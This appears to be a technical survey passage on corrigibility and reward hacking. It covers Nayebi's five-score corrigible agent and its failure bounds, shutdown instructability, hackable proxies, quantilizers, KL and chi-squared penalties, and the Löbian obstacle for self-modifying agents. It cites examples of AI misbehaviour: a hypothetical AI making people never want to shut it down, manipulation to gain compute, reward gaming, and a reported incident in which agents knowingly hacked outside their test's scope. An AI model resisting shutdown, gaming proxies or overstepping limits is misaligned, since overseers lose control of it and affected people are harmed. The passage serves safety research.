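Audere shows a drawback of utility indifference. An agent with Armstrong's compensation would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely, because the compensation cancels out the loss.

The commenter doubted that sane pure bets is desirable. An AI system that has to raise human intelligence could run careful trials with people's consent, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the AI so much that they never want to shut it down. Both plans leave almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button, and the virus works sooner, so sane pure bets favours the virus. This is a good reason to give up the condition in at least some cases. Audere recommends looking for agents that violate one of the two conditions in clear, limited ways, so that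 any loss of performance stays within known bounds.

### Five scores instead of one

Nayebi's design gives up sane pure bets, since its agent passes over the more valuable action whenever approval, honesty or safety is at stake. Nayebi motivates it with another no-go theorem, about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward in a world they see only partly. The theorem assumes that switching off earns nothing from then on, that a "rewire" action replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any honest reward, and that some states people regard as catastrophic earn a positive reward because the reward is an imperfect proxy. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet Soares and colleagues' conditions in all such worlds. An agent that expects any positive reward from continuing won't switch itself off, rewiring earns more than every honest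 plan, and the agent will go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward lies beyond it.

Nayebi therefore splits the reward into five scores. The weights in the last column are an example.

| Score | How the assistant earns or loses it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 4 |
| Switch access | Loses points for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works | 3 |
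| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 2 |
| Low impact | Loses points for changing a set of other quantities, compared with doing nothing | 1 |
| Task | The value of the result to the person, between −B and B | 0.1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum. Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, which normally means that no gain on a lower priority can make up for any loss on a higher one, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Here the weights are finite, so the ranking depends on the gaps between them being large enough. With α₁ to α₅ for the weights from top to bottom, Nayebi requires

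- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c_min|

where c_min is the mildest low-impact penalty other than zero. The switch-access weight α₂ doesn't appear in these requirements, because an assistant that always waits never disables the switch.

Theorem 1 states that, in a single round of the off-switch game, an assistant that perfectly maximises this sum always waits, never lies, and chooses a message with no impact. It tries to do the task well only once these conditions are met. This holds even if the person is unreliable, because the assistant earns its point for waiting whatever the person answers. In the off-switch example above, it would ask, accepting 0.68 instead of 0.7. The proof assumes that a message with no impact is always available.

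A weighted sum is still a single number, so splitting the reward doesn't by itself get around the no-go theorem. Nayebi's games have no rewiring action. If they did, a large enough constant would outweigh any finite weights. Nayebi instead rejects a premise of the theorem by relying on designers to write the five scores into the agent in a form it can't alter.

A shorter version, also called *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026. It adds a penalty for changes to the agent's own values and corrects the low-impact score. The longer version compares the world after the action with the world before it, so the assistant would lose points for changes it didn't cause, such as a battery running down. The workshop version instead compares the world after the action with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing.

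### The bound for one decision

No real agent maximises this sum perfectly, so Theorem 2 allows two kinds of error. Model error is the largest gap, over all possible situations, between the learned score and the true one. Control error is how far the assistant's average score falls short of the best achievable. Nayebi combines them as ε = control error + 4 × model error. The assistant fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or loses any points for impact. Then

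Pr(failure) ≤ Cε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

Each Δ is a safety margin, the least that the assistant would gain on average by replacing one kind of failure with correct behaviour. Take B = 1, c_min = −1 and the weights in the table:

- For waiting, Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.8.
- For telling the truth, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.8.
- For avoiding impact, Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 0.8.

C is therefore about 1.96. If ε = 0.02 (say, a model error and a control error of 0.004 each), the chance of failure is at most about 4%.

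If an assistant acts without approval with probability p, waiting instead would raise its score by at least 2.8p. Its score is within 0.02 of the best, so p can't exceed 0.02/2.8, or about 0.7%. The same reasoning gives 0.7% for lying and 2.5% for impact, and the three add up to the bound. Nayebi's factor of 4 is more cautious than necessary. If a developer measures the control error against the learned score, the only score available in practice, the same argument works with a factor of 2.

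The bound is sensitive to c_min. A value of −1 treats even the slightest impact as the greatest possible. If the mildest penalty is −0.25 instead, Δ₃ falls to 0.05, C rises to about 20.7, and the same ε gives a bound of 41%. At −0.2 the margin is zero. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up to a fixed step, or ignoring impacts below a threshold, which requires deciding in advance how much damage to ignore.

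Multiplying every weight by ten makes the margins ten times larger, but it also makes an equally inaccurate model's errors ten times larger. Reducing the weight on the task helps a little but reduces usefulness. With a task weight of 0.1, a shortfall of 0.02 in the total can mean a loss of 0.2 in the value of the result, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A developer would also have trouble establishing that ε is 0.02. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst error in any situation. A model can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case, and Nayebi's own lower bounds on sampling show how hard it is to find rare cases. Nayebi accurately describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage, but that problem is large. The longer version suggests ways to estimate the scores in a language model,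 such as checking statements against retrieved documents. Nayebi reports that tools for measuring truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and would need richer data for agents that work for hours. Nayebi writes in the workshop version that the framework isn't a "turn-key solution for current LLMs".

Whether a 4% bound on failure is acceptable depends on which failures make up the 4%, because a false remark about the weather and a disabled off switch count equally toward it. The bound is far too high for anyone who thinks shutdown has to work the first time.

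### The bound over many decisions

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to T rounds. The assistant may create other agents, and Nayebi's rules copy the five scores into each of them. It maximises a discounted sum, so a point in the next round counts for γ times as much as a point now, a point two rounds away counts for γ² times as much, and so on. Failing now might improve its score in later rounds, so Nayebi requires each margin to exceed the most that the later rounds could change, which is

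2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

This condition holds only when γ is small. It follows from Nayebi's definitions that the low-impact margin Δ₃ is less than α₄. Because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, B_max is more than 4α₄. The margin can therefore exceed the limit only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. Requiring all three margins to exceed the limit lowers the upper bound on γ to 1/11, and with the example weights the bound is about 0.038.

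Nayebi's appendix gives a ceiling of 1/3 on γ for c_min = −1. Nayebi argues that raising α₄ increases its margin faster than it increases the limit. But α₄ has to stay below the other safety weights, so beyond a certain point they have to rise too, and the limit rises with all of them. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (capping their size). Clipping every round's reward would also shrink the margins, and Nayebi doesn't derive a bound for that case.

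An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 is extremely impatient, and would give up 50 facts now only for more than 550 in the next round. Thornley's fact-finder, which prefers 101 facts in the next step to 50 now, needs a discount factor above 0.49. Nayebi's theorem therefore covers only agents that fall well short of Thornley's low standard of usefulness. These agents behave well partly because they are almost indifferent to the future, as Thornley's Third Theorem would lead us to expect.

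The bound itself is

Pr(failure in any round) ≤ ε_γ · C_Δ · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

Here ε_γ combines the two kinds of error much as ε does, and C_Δ is the sum of the inverse margins after subtracting the limit from each. The factor in brackets grows with the horizon. For ten rounds it is always more than 2.5 billion, because γ has to be below 1/11. With the example weights and γ = 0.03, the bound for two rounds is 4% if ε_γ is below about 0.0002. For ten rounds, ε_γ would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

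The factor is so large because the theorem measures control error over the whole discounted sum, in which a mistake in the tenth round hardly counts. An assistant can be within a millionth of the best total and still fail in the tenth round every time.

Two other parts of Theorem 3 are also weak. One concerns gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents as a meter running from 0 to 1. The theorem limits the chance that the meter passes a level λ to exp(−λ²/2T), given that no failure occurs. For ten rounds, this bound is at least about 0.95 at every level. The other part guarantees that the person is no worse off than if the assistant had shut down immediately. It requires the expected value of the task to be at least B in every round without a failure. Since B is the most the task can be worth, the assistant has to achieve the maximum every time, and even then the theorem allows no error.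 The corresponding result for one round is much more useful. If the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing fails, the guarantee holds in the example for any ε up to about 0.17.

The workshop version has the same margins and the same horizon factor, so this arithmetic applies to it too. That leaves a guarantee for an assistant that makes no errors and gives later rounds very little weight, a usable bound for a round or two, and the single-round theorem. A developer can apply the single-round theorem to each round separately if the assistant comes within ε of the best score in every round and ignores later rounds. The bounds then add up, so ten rounds at ε = 0.02 give a bound of 39%, and a developer who wants 4% needs ε = 0.002. Such an assistant doesn't plan ahead, so a person or another system has to do the planning.

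### Whether the lower priorities matter at all

In the comments on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a reader objected that an agent with ranked priorities will in practice consider only the highest. Predictions are never certain, so almost any action slightly changes the chance of satisfying the top priority. Under a strict ranking, even a tiny change in that chance outweighs every lower priority, so the agent would never get to its task. The reader thought the ranking could work only if the agent looked a very short way ahead and could predict the relevant facts with certainty.

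Nayebi replied that the four safety scores evaluate only the current step. The assistant satisfies deference by waiting, whatever happens later, and the low-impact score compares one step with doing nothing. Only the task score, which ranks lowest, depends on outcomes far in the future. The reader accepted that the formal scheme achieves this, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system that is short-sighted about the safety scores in the right way.

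The objection is decisive against a strict ranking over long horizons. It is weaker against Nayebi's weighted sum, in which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a small enough change in deference. But the reply doesn't quite match Theorem 3, which sums all five scores over all rounds and discounts them together. This is why the margins have to be so large. Scoring safety one step at a time, as the reply describes, would avoid much of the problem but would need a different theorem.

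### What the person has to supply

The safety of an assistant that always asks before acting depends on the answers it gets. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything. If the action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, a perfectly corrigible assistant asks, gets approval and takes the action, which is the more harmful option. An assistant that disables its off switch and then does something useful benefits the person without being corrigible.

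Carey and Everitt work out what would make obedience beneficial. They call an agent shutdown instructable if three things hold:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks whenever, given what they know, they should expect to do better by shutting the agent down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

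Such an agent's expected value to the person is provably at least zero. Whenever shutting down is the better choice, the person asks and the agent obeys. In every other case, letting it continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's power supply, and then even an attentive person would have no reason to switch it off.

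Nayebi's guarantee of benefit in a single round relies on this result, so it also assumes vigilance and caution. The five scores provide only the obedience. If an assistant proposes 20 harmful plans among 1,000 and the person catches 95% of them, one harmful plan still goes ahead. That plan doesn't count as a failure under the 4% bound as long as the assistant was truthful about it and it didn't disturb any quantity in the low-impact score.

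A person who knows little can be vigilant by asking for shutdown every time, but then the agent is useless. More information about what the agent will do lets them ask less often. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Vigilance also doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the benefits outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt also stress that shutdown instructability is a property of an agent paired with a particular person, so a developer who has established it with expert overseers has not established it for customers.

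## Limiting the damage from imperfect proxies

A developer has to write down each of the five scores in Nayebi's design or learn it from examples, so each score is a proxy and may be open to reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when reward hacking is possible in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

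Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy may choose at random, for instance by taking one action 70% of the time and another 30%. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the average total it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are a hackable pair if the agent has two policies π and π′ available such that

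J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if switching from one of the agent's available policies to another can raise the proxy and lower the true value. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

A constant proxy is unhackable, but it gives every policy the same score, so the agent learns nothing from it. An equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, is also unhackable, but a designer who could write one would have little need for a proxy. Designers want a proxy between these extremes that is simpler than the true reward but still unhackable.

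### Why no useful proxy is safe for every policy

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose among all stochastic policies, any unhackable proxy is either constant or equivalent to the true reward, unless the true reward is itself constant.

Suppose an assistant can look up an answer, which is worth 3 to the user, or guess, which is worth 1. Its policy is the probability p that it looks the answer up, and the true value of that policy is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. A proxy that gives a points for looking up and b points for guessing scores the same policy at b + (a − b)p. If a is larger than b, the score rises with p, so the proxy ranks all policies correctly. If a is smaller than b, the score falls as p rises, so the proxy reverses the correct ranking. In the only remaining case, a equals b and every policy gets the same score.

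With more actions and situations, geometry explains why an agent can raise a proxy reward while lowering the true one. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with fixed weights and later visits counting for less. We can therefore draw policies as points on a map where each reward rises steadily in one direction. Suppose the proxy rises towards the east and the true reward rises in a direction 30 degrees north of east. A step almost due south, but slightly east, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An agent that can take small steps in every direction can take this one. Such steps disappear only if both rewards rise in the same direction or one of them is flat.

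Skalse and colleagues give a simple proof that, for agents whose behaviour can depend on what has already happened, an unhackable pair of true and proxy rewards must rank all policies identically. Such an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either the best policy or the worst one from then on. If the pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Suppose another policy matches a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy in true value, but only a 40% chance in proxy score. A coin with a 50% chance of the best policy then has a lower true value than this policy and a higher proxy score, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy has to match the same coin under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical.

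A training method that avoids poor or erratic policies does not remove the problem. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies with close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not how much harm it does or whether training would ever lead to it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but has wonderful results. One example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which nobody would expect from training on clean dishes.

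### When the agent has only a few policies

If the agent has a finite number of policies, a proxy can be unhackable, meaning that no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, an owner can leave details out of the reward as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single detail that stays in.

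The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can toss a coin. Cleaning only the attic, and only if the coin lands heads, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 on average. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse option higher.

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by slowly turning the true reward's direction on the map toward its opposite. At some point, two policies that used to differ will tie for the first time. The reward at that point is unhackable because it has lost one distinction between policies without reversing any.

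*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this theorem. If all the policies lie on one line, they all tie at once, so the first tie gives a constant proxy. The assistant that either always looks answers up or always guesses is an example, because a proxy can only rank its two policies correctly, reverse them or treat them as equal. The exception for finite sets therefore needs at least three policies that don't lie on one line.

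This exception could help a developer who uses a proxy only to choose among, say, twenty finished models. It doesn't cover training a neural network, which adjusts behaviour by small amounts in many directions. It also doesn't identify which proxy is safe, because checking that requires knowing how the true reward ranks the models. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then having people validate the policy before deploying it. Otherwise, they conclude, developers have to restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation.

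### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor had already proposed a way to limit optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where she worked, describes an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what a human might do.

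No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So whatever hidden cost the actions have, as long as it is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q.

Suppose the trusted human causes an accident in one task out of a thousand. With q = 0.01, the bound allows an accident in one task out of ten, and with q = 0.001 it allows one in every task. These worst cases occur when the actions that cause accidents score highest, because they then make up a tenth of the top 1% and all of the top 0.1%. A designer who can accept an accident in at most one task out of a hundred has to keep q at 0.1 or above, or find a safer base distribution.

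Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee against every possible cost achieves a higher expected proxy score. But how much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system that is told to cure cancer and could reduce cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. A quantilizer will probably avoid this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely.

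MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps and the trusted human would take each one time in a hundred, completing the plan once in a trillion attempts. An agent that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.01 may take every step with certainty. If it quantilizes once, over complete plans, its chance of choosing this one is at most one in ten billion. Quantilizing over complete plans requires a trusted distribution over them, which is much harder to supply than one over single steps.

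Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out can be positive as well as negative. Let k be the most that the base distribution loses on this hidden part, on average, and let c be the most that any single action can gain on it. The quantilizer's true reward is then at least its proxy score minus

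k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0, the possible loss is 0.1, as before. With c = 1, it is 99.1. For example, 99% of the human's actions might have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% a hidden loss of 99.1. The average is −0.001, so the human seems almost harmless. If the harmful 1% have the highest proxy scores, the quantilizer chooses only from them. This could happen with a careful professional whose everyday good habits don't appear in the proxy but offset rare disasters in the average.

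Carey proves that if the part of the true objective that the proxy leaves out has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If that part is limited from below but not from above, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the proxy mostly leaves out harms and the trusted behaviour seldom causes them.

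Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. A car had to reach a finish line but earned its proxy reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player earned points that it could collect forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that simply maximised the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got a better true reward. Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, so the abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines is true only for the maximisers. The theoretical guarantee applied to the pinball task, where quantilizers didn't beat imitation. The tests were small, with five runs each, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

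### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, limited how long they optimised the proxy. They ran experiments in simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states. Each world had a true reward and a series of proxies that moved gradually from the true reward towards an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, as they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising. This frequency depends on the mixture of worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. In their experiments, the fall was less severe in agents that gave later rewards little weight.

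The map helps explain why the true reward falls. Its edges are straight walls, because there are limits to how often an agent can be in each situation. An agent climbing the proxy heads east until it reaches a wall, then follows the wall in whichever direction still leads partly east. Suppose the walls have turned the agent 70 degrees north of east, and the true reward rises fastest 30 degrees south of east. These directions are 100 degrees apart, so the proxy still rises slowly while the true reward falls.

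This leads to a stopping rule. The designer assumes that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most θ. The agent continues only while its next step is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, it stops when the next step would be more than 60° from that direction. Until then, no step lowers the true reward, whichever direction within θ is correct. After that, a step could lower it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their method avoids this decline, and derive bounds on how much reward the agent loses by stopping.

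The designer has to know θ and can't work it out from the proxy alone. If the designer sets θ too low, the agent may go past the peak, and if θ is too high, the agent may stop before it has learned much. The rule also requires knowing the direction of each step on the map. Karwowski and colleagues could compute that direction because their worlds had at most a few hundred states and they used an exact planning method. Neural networks learn less smoothly, and Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. A developer who checks quality only occasionally could miss such a collapse.

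In 2023 Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models on a learned reward and judged the results by a separate gold standard reward. Karwowski and colleagues report that the effect was weaker for larger reward models and those with more training data, so a better proxy delays the problem even if the theorem rules out a perfect one.

### Staying close to a reference policy

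Developers who train language models on human feedback usually use a third method. They reduce the proxy reward by a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when such a penalty guarantees an improvement in the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues first replaced the definition of hacking. They consider Skalse and colleagues' requirement too demanding, because a proxy meets it only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. The new definition therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations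 and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earns.

Their guarantee measures distance by the χ² divergence. For each combination of situation and action, take the difference between how often the new policy and the reference policy produce it, square the difference, and divide by the reference policy's frequency. The χ² divergence is the sum of these numbers. If each gain is in units of the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy, the guarantee is

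true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

The proxy can be thought of as a mixture of the true reward and an unrelated error. A policy at this distance could gain at most the square root from the error alone, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a behavior's frequency rises from 1% under the reference policy to 10% under the new policy, while all other behaviors become proportionally less frequent. Then χ² is about 0.82 and the square root term in the bound is about 0.54. If the proxy gain is 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.32. If the proxy gain is 0.5, the bound is below zero, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

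To use this bound, a designer has to estimate r by measuring the true reward on some ordinary behaviour, which is easier than predicting the true reward of behaviour nobody has seen. The new policy also can't do anything the reference policy never does, because χ² would then be infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring the distance between the situations that the two policies reach, as the formula does, instead of comparing only their actions. Two driving policies that steer slightly differently take nearly the same action at any one moment, but over a minute the difference can put one car in a ditch.

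They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty produced a lower true reward than the reference policy, while adding their χ² penalty on situations and actions produced a higher one. Penalties on actions alone were difficult to tune in some settings. The method has broader support than quantilizers do, but the researchers knew the true reward in every test, and a developer normally doesn't.

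### When the usual penalty fails

Most language-model developers use a different measure of distance, the KL divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty on this distance can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

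Suppose ordinary responses score between −3 and 3, but the reward model mistakenly gives one string of nonsense a score of a million. The reference model produces this string once in a trillion attempts. A new model that produces it once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score about 1,000 points higher. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02, so the penalty is small. One in a thousand of its answers is nonsense, and the rest are no better than before.

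The optimum may be far worse. A model that always produces the string has a KL divergence of about 27.6, the logarithm of a trillion. If the developer subtracts β points for each unit of divergence, always producing the string still raises the net score unless β exceeds about 36,000. With a penalty that large, an ordinary improvement of one or two points would hardly change the model's behaviour, so no β both allows useful learning and prevents the nonsense.

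The same penalty works for light-tailed errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a policy that seeks out errors of 10 standard deviations has a divergence of roughly 50, and one that seeks out errors of 20 has a divergence of roughly 200. The divergence grows with the square of the error, so at some point further exploitation isn't worth the penalty. But if errors ten times as large are only a hundred times rarer, each tenfold increase in error adds just 4.6 to the divergence, however large the errors already are.

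The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour. In the example, producing the nonsense once in a thousand attempts gives a χ² of about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound then guarantees essentially no improvement, which is correct. The bound works as long as the proxy's variance under the reference policy is finite, but some heavy-tailed errors have infinite variance.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of some reward models for language models and found them consistent with light tails. KL penalties may therefore have worked because the errors were light-tailed. A developer who switches to a different source of reward, such as an automatic test that an agent can break, has to check the tails again. This is difficult because the errors that matter are extremely rare under the reference policy.

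### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent results concern best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single sample. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem that, as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A developer could then strengthen selection until measured quality stopped improving and be confident of having found the peak. But the stated conditions seem too weak. They require that the true reward be bounded and that stronger selection favour higher scores in a regular way. Both conditions hold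 if the scores follow a bell curve whose centre moves up as selection gets stronger and the true reward is the sine of the score, yet the true reward then rises and falls repeatedly. The conclusion is more plausible where true quality rises and then falls just once as the score increases.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version of best-of-n sampling that adds random noise to the selection, which also gives it a privacy guarantee. The paper assumes that the proxy's errors follow a bell curve. Under ordinary best-of-n sampling, the average error in the chosen response then grows without limit as n increases, so the developer selects more and more for the reward model's mistakes. With noise it approaches a fixed limit. The limits depend on how large the noise is compared with the typical error:

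| Noise, as a multiple of the typical error | Chance that the chosen response outscores an ordinary one on the proxy | Average error in the chosen response, in typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 2 |

Ordinary best-of-n sampling reaches 99% in the middle column at n = 100. The developer gives up some of this apparent success to limit the error, but the guarantee holds only for light-tailed errors.

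Another approach is to repair the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that an agent optimising the repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. The proxy is then no longer hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it may still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

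*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the problem to agents that plan inside a learned simulation of the world. Even if the reward is perfect, an error in the simulation can make a worse policy look better than a good one. The paper proves that this happens for every imperfect simulation, under the same condition on the set of policies as in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, unless the simulation ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. Its response is to tolerate small mistakes and limit how far ahead the agent plans. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulation's probabilities for any situation and action. The simulation and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions if the effective planning horizon is at most

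H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the agent can plan about 11 steps ahead. Planning 101 steps ahead requires a δ of 0.0001, so a horizon roughly ten times as long needs a simulation a hundred times as accurate. The bound is tight: beyond this horizon, some pairs of simulation and reality differ by more than ε. As in Nayebi's bound for the corrigible assistant, δ is a worst-case error, which is hard to establish.

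### Current systems

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Capable agents have made this harder. Großmann opens his paper with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident" and found that agents had recognised that the attack was unintended but still took part. One agent noted that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same.

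The agents were supposed to solve the task within the test's intended scope, but they found a way to pursue it outside that scope. Limits on optimisation would have to prevent this kind of behaviour. A single incident doesn't establish how often it happens, and it is weak evidence about the size of the effects that researchers measured in small simulations and older language models.

To apply the bounds to such agents, a developer would need a trusted base distribution for tasks that take hours, a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, or a correlation between them that holds over long sequences of actions. Each is much harder to establish for long tasks than for a single response to a question. An attack on another company also takes many steps, so limiting each step separately may lead to the same problem as it did for the quantilizer with the six-step plan.

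## Trusting a successor without a full proof

Quantilizers, stopping rules and penalties all constrain an agent whose design stays fixed. But an agent might rewrite its own code or build a successor, and then a guarantee about the old agent is of little use unless it also holds for the new one. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the agent's goals, a million rewrites have about a 63% chance of damaging them at least once. A correct proof has no failure rate, so an agent could avoid this accumulated risk by creating a successor only after proving it safe. However, a theorem in logic limits how far this approach can go.

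### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can derive statements and check every step. The system is sound if everything it proves is true. A system strong enough for basic arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any string. For any claim P, it can therefore express "if this system proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, even a sound system proves such a statement only if it also proves P.

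Nobody has proved or refuted the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a system could prove that it is reliable about this claim, meaning that if it proves the claim, then the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, the system would then also prove the claim itself, which would settle the open problem.

Suppose the system proves "if this system proves P, then P". The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if this system proves S, then P".

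1. If the system proves S, it also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together with S, this gives P. So a proof of S would lead to a proof of P.
2. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if this system proves S, then it proves P".
3. Combining this with the supposition, it proves "if this system proves S, then P".
4. That sentence is S. The system has therefore proved S, and by step 1 it proves P.

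If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this statement also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its own kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), describes tiling agents as ones that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which then do the same, so that the pattern repeats.

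Suppose an agent controls a dam and acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action won't cause a flood. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face situations the agent hasn't thought through. Instead, the agent has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action won't cause a flood, and that the action therefore won't cause one.

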